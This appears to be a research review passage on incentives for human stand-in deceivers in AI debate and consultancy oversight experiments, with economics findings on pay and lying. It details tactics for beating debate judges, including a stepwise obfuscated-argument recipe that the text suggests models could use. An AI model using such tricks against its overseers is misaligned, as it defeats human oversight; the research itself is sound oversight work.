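The low pay is a reason to be careful with the one positive finding. In the one-turn study, a third group of judges had the story for 90 seconds with no help, and they were right 62.5 to 70.2 percent of the time. The quotations added between 4 and 10 points. But writers with wrong answers had chosen half of those quotations, for a few seconds' pay apiece. More determined deceivers might have picked more misleading passages and eliminated the gain. That would also have lowered the scores in the "quotations only" column, so the column is an imperfect baseline for the arguments.

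Lack of effort by writers defending right answers could explain the null result. These writers had almost no financial reason to improve an adequate argument and, in the one-turn study, did not know for certain that their answer was right. The obvious test would have been to raise the bonus for right answers without changing anything else. The two-turn study did not come close to this, raising the maximum pay for an argument for a right answer by only 10 cents. However, raters gave the honest counter-arguments the highest scores, and reading them still did not improve the judges' performance.

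Other explanations have nothing to do with effort. In the one-turn study, neither writer saw the other's argument, so the honest writer could not have answered the lie, however hard they tried. Some judges also ignored the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had decided to do so, either from the start or after finding the arguments too misleading, and better writing can't help a judge who doesn't read it.

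In a reply to Bowman's post, Beth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debate experiments, said her team had also tried debates about stories. They found that people often can't explain why they think a text implies something, because they pick it up from the style and choice of words. If so, paying the honest writers more would have helped only up to a point. Barnes guessed, though, that the main problem in the New York study was that the debates were too short.

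Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why their own debates worked better the following year. Their debaters had to keep defending their claims for as long as the judge wanted, which discouraged them from lying. The judges could ask questions. And the judges never had the story, whereas the earlier judges may have learned more from skimming it than from anything the writers told them.

Short debates can still help judges. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments, with only three turns of up to 100 words per side. The share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Those judges had no text to consult, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic, so there was more for the debates to correct.

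Bowman took the one-turn result as "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice, which seems about right. Michael and colleagues got a better result, but they changed the debaters, the length of the debates and the judges' access to the story all at once, so we can't tell whether weak honest arguments had held debate back in 2022.

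## Did contractors and competitive debaters deceive better?

The most damaging lie in this literature came from researchers trying to break their own rules. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI and its contractors argued with one another about physics puzzles and looked for ways to win while defending the wrong answer. In 2023, researchers at New York University hired student debaters and ranked them on leaderboards. Both groups were more skilled than the freelance writers of 2022, and both had reasons to deceive well other than piece rates.

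### Breaking the rules from inside

OpenAI first planned to have two debaters alternate statements of up to 350 characters, then have a large number of Mechanical Turk workers read the transcripts and choose an answer. When the workers rushed, Barnes and colleagues switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one.

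The team then dropped its planned statistical comparisons. It aimed instead for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript, and for everyone involved to come away feeling that lying was a losing strategy. The team ran debates, worked out which trick had beaten the rules, wrote a new rule against it and ran the debates again. A successful lie counted as a finding, so the debaters who lied had good reason to look for more.

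The first trick was to evade questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

The team responded by having each round focus on a single disputed claim, and liars began to exploit ambiguous wording. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The liar used whichever meaning suited the step being challenged, and the honest side had too few characters to explain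 the switch.

Liars also won by breaking a problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking the liar's framework tended to do worse than one who had put forward a framework first.

To counter ambiguity, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved before the opponent knew where the debate would go. A person can't be copied, so the human version had to rely on teammates or on rewinding the debate. Rewinding required some good faith from both players, even though one of them was supposed to deceive as well as they could. Elsewhere, the team deliberately favoured the dishonest debater, who for a time could choose which objection the next round would examine.

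In August 2020, the team looked for outsiders to play the deceiver. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception", and who believed that some dishonest strategy should win. The last requirement is a clever way to select for motivation, since a person who thinks debate is broken will want to prove it.

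People willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for five hours a week over at least two months, could earn $30 an hour. The deceivers were offered no pay, although Barnes asked whether pay or prizes would attract more of them. Prizes for dishonest wins were a possible later step if the first deceivers found no flaw in the debate mechanism itself. Until then, trained and paid honest debaters would face unpaid newcomers, so the protocol's passing the test would have been weak evidence that it worked. By December, the team had reported a flaw that it could not fix.

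### A lie whose author cannot find the error

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano called this flaw the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step is true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is false.

Their simplest example is a number hundreds of digits long. A standard test shows that it has factors, but nobody has found them. The liar says it has none, arguing first that there are no factors below some number X and second that there are none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

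A judge could learn to distrust that particular trick. Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe that is harder to spot:

1. Take the false answer, F, that you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim, A, that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has about a 50 percent chance of being true.
3. Argue that A is true and that A implies F.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, with a new claim for each.

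In formal logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two statements in step 3 is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which statement is false. Splitting both statements again gives four, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false. If each round of debate follows only one branch and the honest debater has to guess which, the chance of reaching the false statement is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the debate ends on a true statement, and a judge who checks it will find nothing wrong.

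Barnes had run into the problem in physics while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both; otherwise you could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, Barnes used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the mistake was.

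Telling judges to distrust long arguments doesn't help, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each had around 30 statements before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single statement. The judge also can't rely on an honest debater who says "there is an error in there somewhere", because a liar can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

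It is less clear how well the trick works on judges. Barnes told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in the transcripts, Barnes answered, "Not systematically". So the obfuscated argument has no measured deception rate. It also falls short of the team's standard for a negative result, which was either a dishonest strategy that wins reliably or a clear account of why debate is impossible for some class of questions.

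It is still the best example of what strongly motivated people can find. The team had been playing and rewriting the game for more than a year. They understood the physics, knew the rules thoroughly, and could spend days on a lie that might not work. A freelancer with about three minutes per argument could not have done this, and a larger bonus per judge would have helped only if it also paid for months of work on the game.

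Barnes also said that models might be able to use this strategy even though people are not naturally good at it. If so, even full effort from people would not give an upper bound. Barnes told Filan that strong assurance was probably out of reach, but hoped to do better than "humans tried to break it and they couldn't" by giving principled reasons why the rules exclude whole classes of strategies.

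### Debaters on a leaderboard

Julian Michael recalled in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the New York researchers hired about half of the university's debate team for the 2023 experiment. Competitive debaters are used to defending whichever side they draw, so they should find it easier than most people to argue for an answer they know is wrong.

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score. Michael and colleagues mention no pay rate for debating and no bonus for winning, in the paper or its appendices. But the same 19 people debated and judged, and all were employees of the university, so the debaters were presumably paid by the hour too. If so, they earned nothing extra for lying better, whereas the freelancers of 2022 got a small bonus for each judge they misled.

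In place of money there were points. At the end of a session, the judge's score was

S(judge) = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue for another round. The logarithm makes honesty the best policy for judges, because they maximise their expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. Each debater's score was

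S(debater) = log₂(q),

where q is the judge's final probability for the answer that the debater defended. Debaters paid no penalty for length, because the researchers did not want a debater who expected to lose to hurry the end along. Participants appeared on three leaderboards, one for judging, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones, and the researchers asked them to maximise their average score on each.

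Under this formula, a debater scores −0.01 if the judge ends up 99 percent convinced, −1 at 50 percent and −6.6 at 1 percent. A liar therefore gains about one point by convincing an undecided judge, and loses more than five if that judge becomes almost certain of the truth.

This matters for the deception rate. Suppose a cautious liar always leaves the judge at 40 percent for the wrong answer. The liar loses every verdict and averages −1.32. A bolder liar brings the judge to 95 percent in half of the debates and gets caught in the other half, leaving the judge at 5 percent. The bold liar deceives the judge half of the time but averages −2.20. A dishonest debater who took the leaderboard seriously would choose the cautious lie, and the measured deception rate would be lower than that debater could have achieved. (Student debaters may have cared more about winning rounds than about their average,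 in which case the formula mattered less.)

There is also direct evidence that points did not motivate full effort, although it concerns judges rather than debaters. Michael and colleagues set the length penalty so low that a judge who was 90 percent sure would gain from another round if it raised their confidence by even two percentage points. Yet in 25 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round. The researchers suspect that they had not accounted for the time and effort of judging another round. Rereading a story in search of a better lie also takes a dishonest debater time and effort.

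Participants could also improve through regular feedback meetings, where they reviewed sessions that had gone wrong and traded advice. A dishonest consultant could, for example, say that the text held no evidence for the other answer, or disarm a suspicious judge by seeming cooperative. Judges learned to demand quotations from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. This practice probably made the liars better, but it also meant that they faced judges who had told the same kinds of lies themselves.

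### Ten points between debate and consultancy

Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates between humans and 74 percent of 96 consultancies with human consultants. This gap has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

Accuracy alone understates the damage that consultants did. A judge who guessed 50 percent at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by the experiment's own measure, judges who talked to a consultant did worse on average than if they had guessed 50 percent without any discussion. Judges in consultancies were right three times out of four, but they were sometimes very sure of a wrong answer, which lowers a logarithmic score sharply.

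The effect is small for the size of the sample. The published percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from zero to 21 points. One more wrong verdict in debate would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. The study also had two settings in which GPT-4 argued, so there are six possible comparisons between settings, and the researchers report only this one as significant. Correcting for all six would remove the significance, but that is probably too strict, since human debate against human consultancy was the main comparison.

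Data collection was also uneven. Debates ran from February to August 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and people joined and left in between. The judges had more practice with debates, which could have made consultancy look worse than it is, but the consultants were also new to their role, which could have made it look better.

Michael and colleagues disclosed all this and ran some checks. After they adjusted for differences in skill between judges, the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in consultancy as in debate, and the gap was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). They also found little sign that the choice of story or question drove the outcomes. These checks did not adjust for who was debating or how much practice the debaters had. The result is decent evidence that debate helped these judges, though the size of the benefit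 is uncertain.

### Where the lies worked

The researchers also read every session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the causes. A session could have several.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
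| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Michael and colleagues think these causes support their hope that greater skill will favour the honest side in debate. More careful judges would also not stop so early. But better consultants would hide evidence even more effectively.

But they tagged only the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. Half-hearted lying would show up in the other 130 debates, where the judge chose correctly and a better lie might have changed the outcome. After each session, the debaters rated how well each side had used the available evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper does not report those ratings separately for honest and dishonest debaters, which would be a useful comparison.

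The table also suggests that effort matters more in debate than in consultancy. In consultancies, 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts came from evidence that stayed hidden. If half of the consultants were dishonest, about 19 of the 25 were successful deceptions, so roughly two thirds of the successful deceptions involved leaving something out. Omission takes little effort, and a bored consultant can do it nearly as well as a keen one. In a debate, the opponent quotes the missing passage, and the liar then has to find an explanation that fits both the passage and the wrong answer, which may take a long time. If the students were holding back, the true deception rate in debate could be well above the measured 16 percent, while the 40 percent in consultancy might be closer to their best.

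### Skill and motivation against cash

The deception rate was roughly 30 percent in the one-turn study of 2022 and 16 percent in the students' debates, but we can't judge from these rates whether debaters lied better than freelancers. The two sets of judges worked under different rules, and the students who lied faced other trained debaters, so their lower success rate may only mean that the honest side was better too.

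OpenAI's insiders came up with a way to lie, the obfuscated argument, that works at least in principle on any question with a long enough argument. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. This may be because the debates were about stories, where a dispute usually comes down to passages that someone can quote, whereas a physics argument can branch for as long as the liar wants. Or the students may never have looked for such arguments. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, and the scoring didn't reward anyone for spending weeks on a new kind of lie.

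Insiders have a conflict of interest that hired debaters lack. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and a researcher who hopes debate works may not try as hard to deceive as a sceptic would. The risk doesn't seem large here, because the same laboratory had published two null results on debate the year before. OpenAI's team reported a flaw in a method its own members had helped invent.

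Michael and colleagues think that finding the strongest dishonest strategies will take much more pressure on the dishonest side, which may become practical only with AI debaters. In 2023, they could have run a smaller test by paying half of the dishonest debaters for every verdict they won, leaving the other half with only the leaderboard, and comparing how often each group fooled the judge.

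## Does higher pay make people try harder?

Paying debaters for each verdict they win will produce better lies only if the money makes them work harder and the extra work improves the lies. Economists and psychologists have tested both steps many times on other kinds of work. Money often gets people to spend more time and attention on a task, but it improves the result much less reliably, especially when the task calls for ingenuity.

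### When money controls what people want

People bring their own motives to an experiment. They may be curious, want to look clever or want to go home. Vernon Smith, a founder of experimental economics, argued that an experimenter can override these motives by paying people based on what they do, which economists call inducing value. In Smith's market experiments, each buyer could redeem units of an imaginary commodity for a set amount of cash, which gave them a reason to bid for it.

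Of the conditions for this, salience and dominance matter most here. Salience means the reward depends on what participants do, in a way they understand. Neither a fee for showing up nor an hourly wage is salient. Dominance means the reward is large enough to outweigh everything else participants care about, including the effort and tedium of the task.

Dominance is hard to check. In Smith (1980), *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, a participant's utility is U(M, E), where M is money and E is the effort of earning it. The experimenter sets M but cannot observe how much the participant dislikes E, so never knows the net reward. Smith's practical answer was to make rewards large relative to the complexity of the task. In two of the market experiments, traders also got a 5-cent commission on top of their profits.

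Researchers who hire human stand-ins know how much a successful lie pays, but not how much effort it takes to think of one. The freelance writers of 2022 had a salient bonus, but it was probably too small to outweigh the effort of earning it, since five more minutes on a lie might have earned them an extra 25 cents. The student debaters of 2023 competed for points. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) quotes Smith, who expected points and make-believe profits to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs".

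A reward can also fail to be salient because people don't understand the formula behind it. In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy describes an experiment by Danz and colleagues on a popular rule for paying people to report probabilities honestly. The participants knew the true probability and only had to state it. Yet more than 40 percent of the reports were wrong when the researchers explained how the payment worked, and people were most truthful when the researchers left out the numbers. The student debaters' logarithmic score may not have influenced them as intended.

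### Seventy-four experiments

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that compared people who received no, low or high performance pay. Healy (2025) still calls the review the classic reference in the course slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Pay most often made no difference to average performance, although it often made results less variable. It improved performance in many tasks where attention helps, such as remembering lists, making simple predictions and doing clerical work, but worsened performance in a few studies.

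Introducing a small amount of performance pay, which makes the reward salient in Smith's terms, often changed results. Raising that pay from a small amount to a large one, which makes the reward more dominant, usually didn't.

One study in the review found that performance pay increased effort on both recall and recognition tasks, but improved scores much more on recall. Libby and Lipe had people study 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they got right, with a $5 bonus for the top five. The people with performance pay worked about three minutes longer. When they had to recall the items unaided, they averaged 12.0 right, compared with 9.8 for the others. When they only had to recognise the items in a longer list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8.

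Extra effort can also make people perform worse. Arkes and colleagues asked people to predict which students had won honours from their grades, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66 percent right. Those who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment, and got 63 percent right. In two other studies, people who were paid for the answer took longer to solve puzzles that needed an unorthodox idea. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who tried harder were less likely to notice the surprising solution.

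The review has some weaknesses. Camerer and Hogarth collected studies they happened to know of, along with every relevant article published in four economics journals between 1990 and 1998. They counted results instead of pooling them, so a real but modest effect that several small studies each missed would appear as several findings of no effect.

A more formal analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, summarised by Camerer and Hogarth, covered 47 studies. Most of the 41 that measured how much people produced found that higher pay increased it. The other six measured how well people did the work and found weak effects. These six are more relevant to deception experiments, which depend on quality, but they are too few to be strong evidence. Another review, by Bonner, Young and Hastie, found that higher pay often improved performance on tasks such as spotting typos and enduring pain, but almost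 never on problem-solving.

### Skill, effort and the task

Camerer and Hogarth explain this mixture with an analogy to a factory. "Capital" is what a person brings to the task, such as know-how, tricks and experience. "Labor" is mental effort, which depends on pay and on how much the person enjoys the work. "Production" is what the task requires. In an experiment lasting an hour or two, pay can increase labor but can hardly change capital.

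They left the framework informal, but its main point fits in one line. Let e(w) be the effort a person makes at pay w, and q(e) the quality that this effort produces. Then

change in quality per extra dollar = q′(e) × e′(w).

The effect of higher pay depends on how much effort an extra dollar buys and how much that effort improves the work. If either is close to zero, higher pay will barely improve the work.

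Higher pay does little to increase effort among people who are already keen, as volunteers for experiments often are. Extra effort also does little to improve results when a task is very easy or very hard. In one study, people heard four digits and repeated them, sometimes adding one to each. Their pupils widened more when the pay was higher, a sign of concentration, but they were already right 88 percent of the time at low pay and didn't improve. In a bidding game where the best bid is extremely difficult to work out, playing for real money didn't improve the average bid and made the bids more scattered.

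Skill can take the place of effort. Camerer and Hogarth guess that one session of practice improves performance roughly as much as doubling or tripling the pay. Skill can also make pay more effective. In an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt, performance pay cut the error rate from 44 to 21 percent among people who scored high on a test of perceptual ability, while the others didn't improve. A bonus may therefore help more when researchers have selected participants for talent, as they did with the freelance writers and the student debaters.

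Over longer periods, pay can also motivate people to build skill. A person who expects good money for months of work may take lessons, ask for advice or practise. Camerer and Hogarth warn that laboratory results may therefore understate the effect of pay outside the laboratory. Unlike the freelance writers, the OpenAI team had time to build skill in this way.

### Can a small bonus be worse than none?

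Smith's theory treats money as adding to people's other motives. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* that a small payment can weaken those motives by more than the motivation it adds.

In one experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for showing up. One group earned nothing more, and the other three earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer (about 3, 29 and 86 US cents). In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected money for charity from door to door, and kept nothing, 1 percent or 10 percent of what they raised.

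*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested the idea on a much larger scale. It paid 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers a flat $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and workers got one point for each pair of presses. They were divided among 18 versions of the task, about 550 to each. One group received no bonus. The others in the table received a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, 1 cent per 100 points or 10 cents per 100 points.

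| Average result | No bonus | Very small | Larger | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 28.4 | 23.1 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 | 219 | – |
| Points from key presses | 1,521 | 1,883 | 2,029 | 2,175 |

The smallest payment produced the worst results in Haifa and in the charity collection, but on Mechanical Turk, even one cent per thousand points raised output by 24 percent.

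The evidence that very small pay lowers performance is weaker than its reputation. The drop from no pay to very small pay has a p-value of about 0.09 in the quiz and 0.10 in the charity collection. Much of the quiz result came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students offered 0.1 shekels got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 offered no bonus. When Gneezy and Rustichini left these students out, the average was 30.7 with the small bonus and 33.1 without it, and the difference was no longer significant.

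Individual differences were also large. Rydval and Ortmann, whom Decision Science News quotes, compared the middle-ranked students in each pay group and found a gap of at most 13 correct answers, no more than the gap between the upper and lower quartiles within a single well-paid group. So selecting better participants could matter as much as how they are paid.

As DellaVigna and Pope point out, the Mechanical Turk result doesn't refute the Haifa one, because pressing two keys for ten minutes is so dull that there is little enjoyment for a small payment to reduce. Writing a clever lie is more like solving a puzzle, so a token bonus might make it less enjoyable. But Gneezy and Rustichini think small payments backfire because an offer of money makes people see a favour or a challenge as a transaction. Freelancers on Upwork already see their work that way, so the risk seems greater with student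 debaters who compete for pride, if researchers start paying them a few cents per verdict.

Students and economists both predicted these effects poorly. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer. They could give 0.1 shekels of this to the person taking the quiz, and 87 percent chose to do so, even though this payment led to worse results. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast their results. The experts made the opposite mistake, underestimating output at the lowest bonus by about 12 percent on average. An experimenter's hunch that a bonus is large enough may be similarly unreliable.

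### How quickly the returns shrink

DellaVigna and Pope used their results to estimate how effort responds to pay. In their model, a worker chooses effort e to maximise

(s + p) × e − k × e^(1+γ) / (1 + γ),

where s is the worker's motivation without a bonus, p is the bonus per point, and the last term is the cost of effort. The constants k and γ set how large the cost is and how steeply it rises. The worker stops when one more point costs as much as it is worth, which gives

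e = ((s + p) / k)^(1/γ).

They estimated γ at about 33. Since s was tiny, multiplying the bonus by ten multiplies effort by about 10^(1/33), or 1.07. This matches the 7 percent rise in the table from the 1-cent to the 10-cent bonus. For a 4-cent bonus, the model predicted 2,116 points, and the workers scored 2,132.

The 7 percent estimate doesn't carry over to writing lies, because the task behind it was limited by how fast people can move their fingers. A pilot study suggested that nobody could score more than 3,500 points. A writer offered ten times the bonus could easily spend twice as long on an argument. But the estimate does show that even when effort translates directly into results, a bonus can be effective at first and then have almost no further effect as it grows.

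DellaVigna and Pope also tried to motivate workers without money. They told one group that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000 points, told a second that they would see how they ranked, and asked a third to try as hard as they could. These messages raised output by between 15 and 21 percent, less than the smallest bonus did. The second message resembles the New York debaters' leaderboards. If the comparison holds, the leaderboards made the debaters work somewhat harder, but higher pay could have raised their effort further.

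### A month's pay for a puzzle

Enke and colleagues (2023) tested whether findings of no effect could be explained by low stakes. They ran the experiment in Nairobi, where Gneezy says they could offer participants more than a month's pay for avoiding well-known errors of reasoning. They compared this with ordinary laboratory pay and purely hypothetical rewards. People took 40 percent longer to respond under the very high stakes, so the money clearly mattered to them, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

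One of the problems was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. About 20 percent of participants solved the version about cards and colours, and offering a month's wages made no noticeable difference. About 60 percent solved a version with a familiar setting, checking the drinking age in a bar. The reward was salient and about as dominant as a researcher could make it, so the low success rate on the abstract version wasn't due to a failure to meet Smith's conditions. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, participants lacked the right capital for that version.

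Ariely and colleagues found that very large rewards could also worsen performance in tasks that draw on memory, creativity or motor skill. Charness and Kuhn (2010) cite this result in *Lab Labor* as evidence that large stakes do not necessarily reduce mistakes. But Gneezy mentions one study in which modest pay substantially reduced the classic error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

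Gneezy, who co-wrote the Haifa study, concludes that experimental economists should usually keep paying for performance but should stop requiring it for publication. Clearer instructions or more time may achieve as much for less money. He also argues that hypothetical rewards may be enough to show the direction of an effect, but that measuring its size requires real and sufficiently high stakes.

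In oversight experiments, modestly paid deceivers may be good enough for comparing debate with consultancy, if they slack equally in both. Setting an upper bound on deception requires measuring its size, which needs much stronger incentives.

### What this predicts for the writing of lies

None of these studies paid people different amounts to write misleading arguments, so any prediction for that task has to be inferred from other tasks. The task is open-ended, because there is no top score and nobody knows what the best lie would be. It also takes skill, and feedback comes late. The freelance writers got theirs after a whole batch of arguments.

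It also combines several kinds of work, and pay probably affects them differently.

| Part of the work | Closest tasks in the evidence | What pay did there |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a story for useful quotations | Recalling lists, spotting typos | Often improved results |
| Guessing what a judge will believe | Predicting outcomes from past cases | Sometimes helped, sometimes hurt |
| Finding an unexpected way to read the story | Puzzles that need an unorthodox idea | Slowed people down in two studies |

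A larger bonus should therefore make writers search more thoroughly and submit fewer lazy arguments. It probably won't lead them to invent a new kind of lie, at least within a single session. It should work better with quick feedback, since Camerer and Hogarth doubt that pay has much effect on people who can't tell how well they have been doing. The evidence favours giving writers a day of practice against real judges over doubling the bonus.

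Pay is likely to improve the worst lies more than the best ones. On Mechanical Turk, 20 percent of workers without a bonus scored below 1,000 points, compared with less than 8 percent of those on any piece rate. In Haifa, nobody in the two best-paid groups got fewer than 16 answers right. The strongest performers can benefit too. The ten best students averaged 45.5 correct answers at 1 shekel each, compared with 40.1 at 0.1 shekels.

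Raising the worst arguments to an adequate standard would increase the average deception rate. But a developer worried about a capable model also needs to know about the best lie, because a model that found it could use it repeatedly. Camerer and Hogarth note that in creative work such as research and development, one person's discovery can count for the whole group. Looking for ways to beat an oversight protocol is also creative work. Hogarth and colleagues found that stiff penalties for bad forecasts made people experiment more, which reduced their overall performance. An oversight researcher would want a deceiver to experiment even if most of the lies failed, so a lower average may be worth accepting to find the best lie.

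A bonus that has no effect is therefore hard to interpret. If researchers double the pay and the deception rate doesn't change, the deceivers may already have been doing their best, which would support using their results as an upper bound. But the new bonus may still have been too small to change their effort, or they may have worked harder but lacked the skill to do better. Camerer and Hogarth recommend measuring effort directly, for instance through response times. If better-paid writers spend no longer on each story, the bonus has probably failed to motivate them. If they spend twice as long and fool no more judges, more money is unlikely to help, and the researchers should try training or different people.

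The experiment would also need about 390 dishonest consultancies at each level of pay to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the deception rate from 40 to 50 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The New York experiment had roughly 48 in total.

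## Does higher pay make people lie more often, or better?

A bigger bonus might make a stand-in more willing to mislead the judge, or more careful in working out what the judge will suspect. It might also make the stand-in more or less believable. Experimenters have found that money affects each of these differently. They studied willingness to lie with dice and small sums of cash, strategic thinking with simple games, and believability mostly by having people judge whether strangers were lying.

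### Giving up money to stay honest

In 2005 Gneezy published an experiment with pairs of strangers, a sender and a receiver. The sender knew how much money two options would give each person. The sender told the receiver that one of the options would earn the receiver more, and the receiver had to choose knowing only that claim. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36 percent of senders lied. When the same $1 gain cost the receiver $10, 17 percent lied. When the lie gained the sender $10 and cost the receiver $10, 52 percent lied.

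More people lied when they stood to gain more, but nearly half still told the truth with $10 at stake. Economists call this willingness to give up money to avoid lying "lying aversion."

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) used a simpler task with no victim. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs (about 80 US cents each at the time), and a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a fair die lands on each number a sixth of the time, so the reports of a large group show how much lying went on.

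Of 389 first-time participants, 35 percent claimed the 5 francs and only 6.4 percent reported a 6, which paid nothing. If nobody lies to earn nothing, those 6.4 percent are the sixth of honest participants who rolled a 6, so about 39 percent of all participants were honest. Similarly, at most 22 percent were willing to claim the maximum whatever they rolled. Another 27 percent claimed 4 francs, far more than the sixth expected by chance, so some people lied without taking all they could. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these partial liars wanted to look honest, to themselves or to others. When the researchers removed the die roll and let 34 students choose a payment, 29 took the full 5 francs. This means participants in the die experiment had held back mostly because they didn't want to lie, though a few may also have disliked looking greedy.

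Tripling the payments did not make people lie more often. 33 percent claimed the maximum with the higher payments and 39 percent did in the comparison group, a difference small enough to be chance. Experience had a much larger effect. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share claiming the maximum rose from 32 percent the first time to 52 percent the second.

A simple model can explain why higher stakes might not make people lie more often. Suppose a person lies when the gain from lying, g, is greater than the discomfort, c. If c is fixed, a large enough g will make anyone lie. But taking 15 francs dishonestly may feel worse than taking 5. If the discomfort grows in proportion to the gain, so that c = k × g, then g cancels out, and the person lies only when k is less than 1, whatever the size of the gain.

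Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled the results of 90 experiments in which people could misreport something only they knew. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and higher stakes made little difference. However, *The truth about lies*, a review of 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, found that dishonesty depends on the size of the reward and on whether the lie hurts someone else. That review included sender-receiver games like Gneezy's along with dice and coin flips, so the two analyses cover slightly different behaviour.

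Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) found that higher pay increased lying when lies could not be detected, but not in an ordinary die-roll task. To make lies undetectable, they used a "mind game", in which people think of a number, roll a die and say whether the two match. Nobody else can know what number a person thought of. The result suggests that fear of exposure, and not just conscience, kept some of the die-rollers honest when the stakes rose. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had found that anonymous reporting made hardly any difference, but they did not combine anonymity with higher pay.

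An average can also hide opposite responses to higher pay. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) suggest that some people ignore the size of the payoff, some lie more as it grows, and some lie less. A bonus may therefore change who lies without changing the average.

### Permission to mislead

Nobody told these people to lie, but a dishonest consultant is instructed to mislead. Whether that role removes people's aversion to lying depends on where the aversion comes from, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi discuss several theories.

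One theory is that liars feel guilty about disappointing someone who trusted them. Being assigned to lie should remove much of that guilt, because a judge who expects lies half of the time trusts them less. If people mainly want others to think them honest, the assignment should reduce their reluctance even more, because everyone knows that the researchers chose the answer. But if people dislike the act of saying something false, as other experiments suggest, they may still be reluctant even when they have permission to lie.

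The role probably removes most people's reluctance to take part. Those who would still object can turn the job down, and a debating society attracts people who don't mind arguing for whichever side they draw. It is less certain that the role makes people willing to tell whatever lie would work. Gneezy distinguishes lying from deception with the example of a 58-year-old man talking to a stranger. The man would be lying if he said he was closer to 40 than to 50, whereas saying he is closer to 50 than to 40 is true but may lead the stranger to conclude that he is in his late forties.

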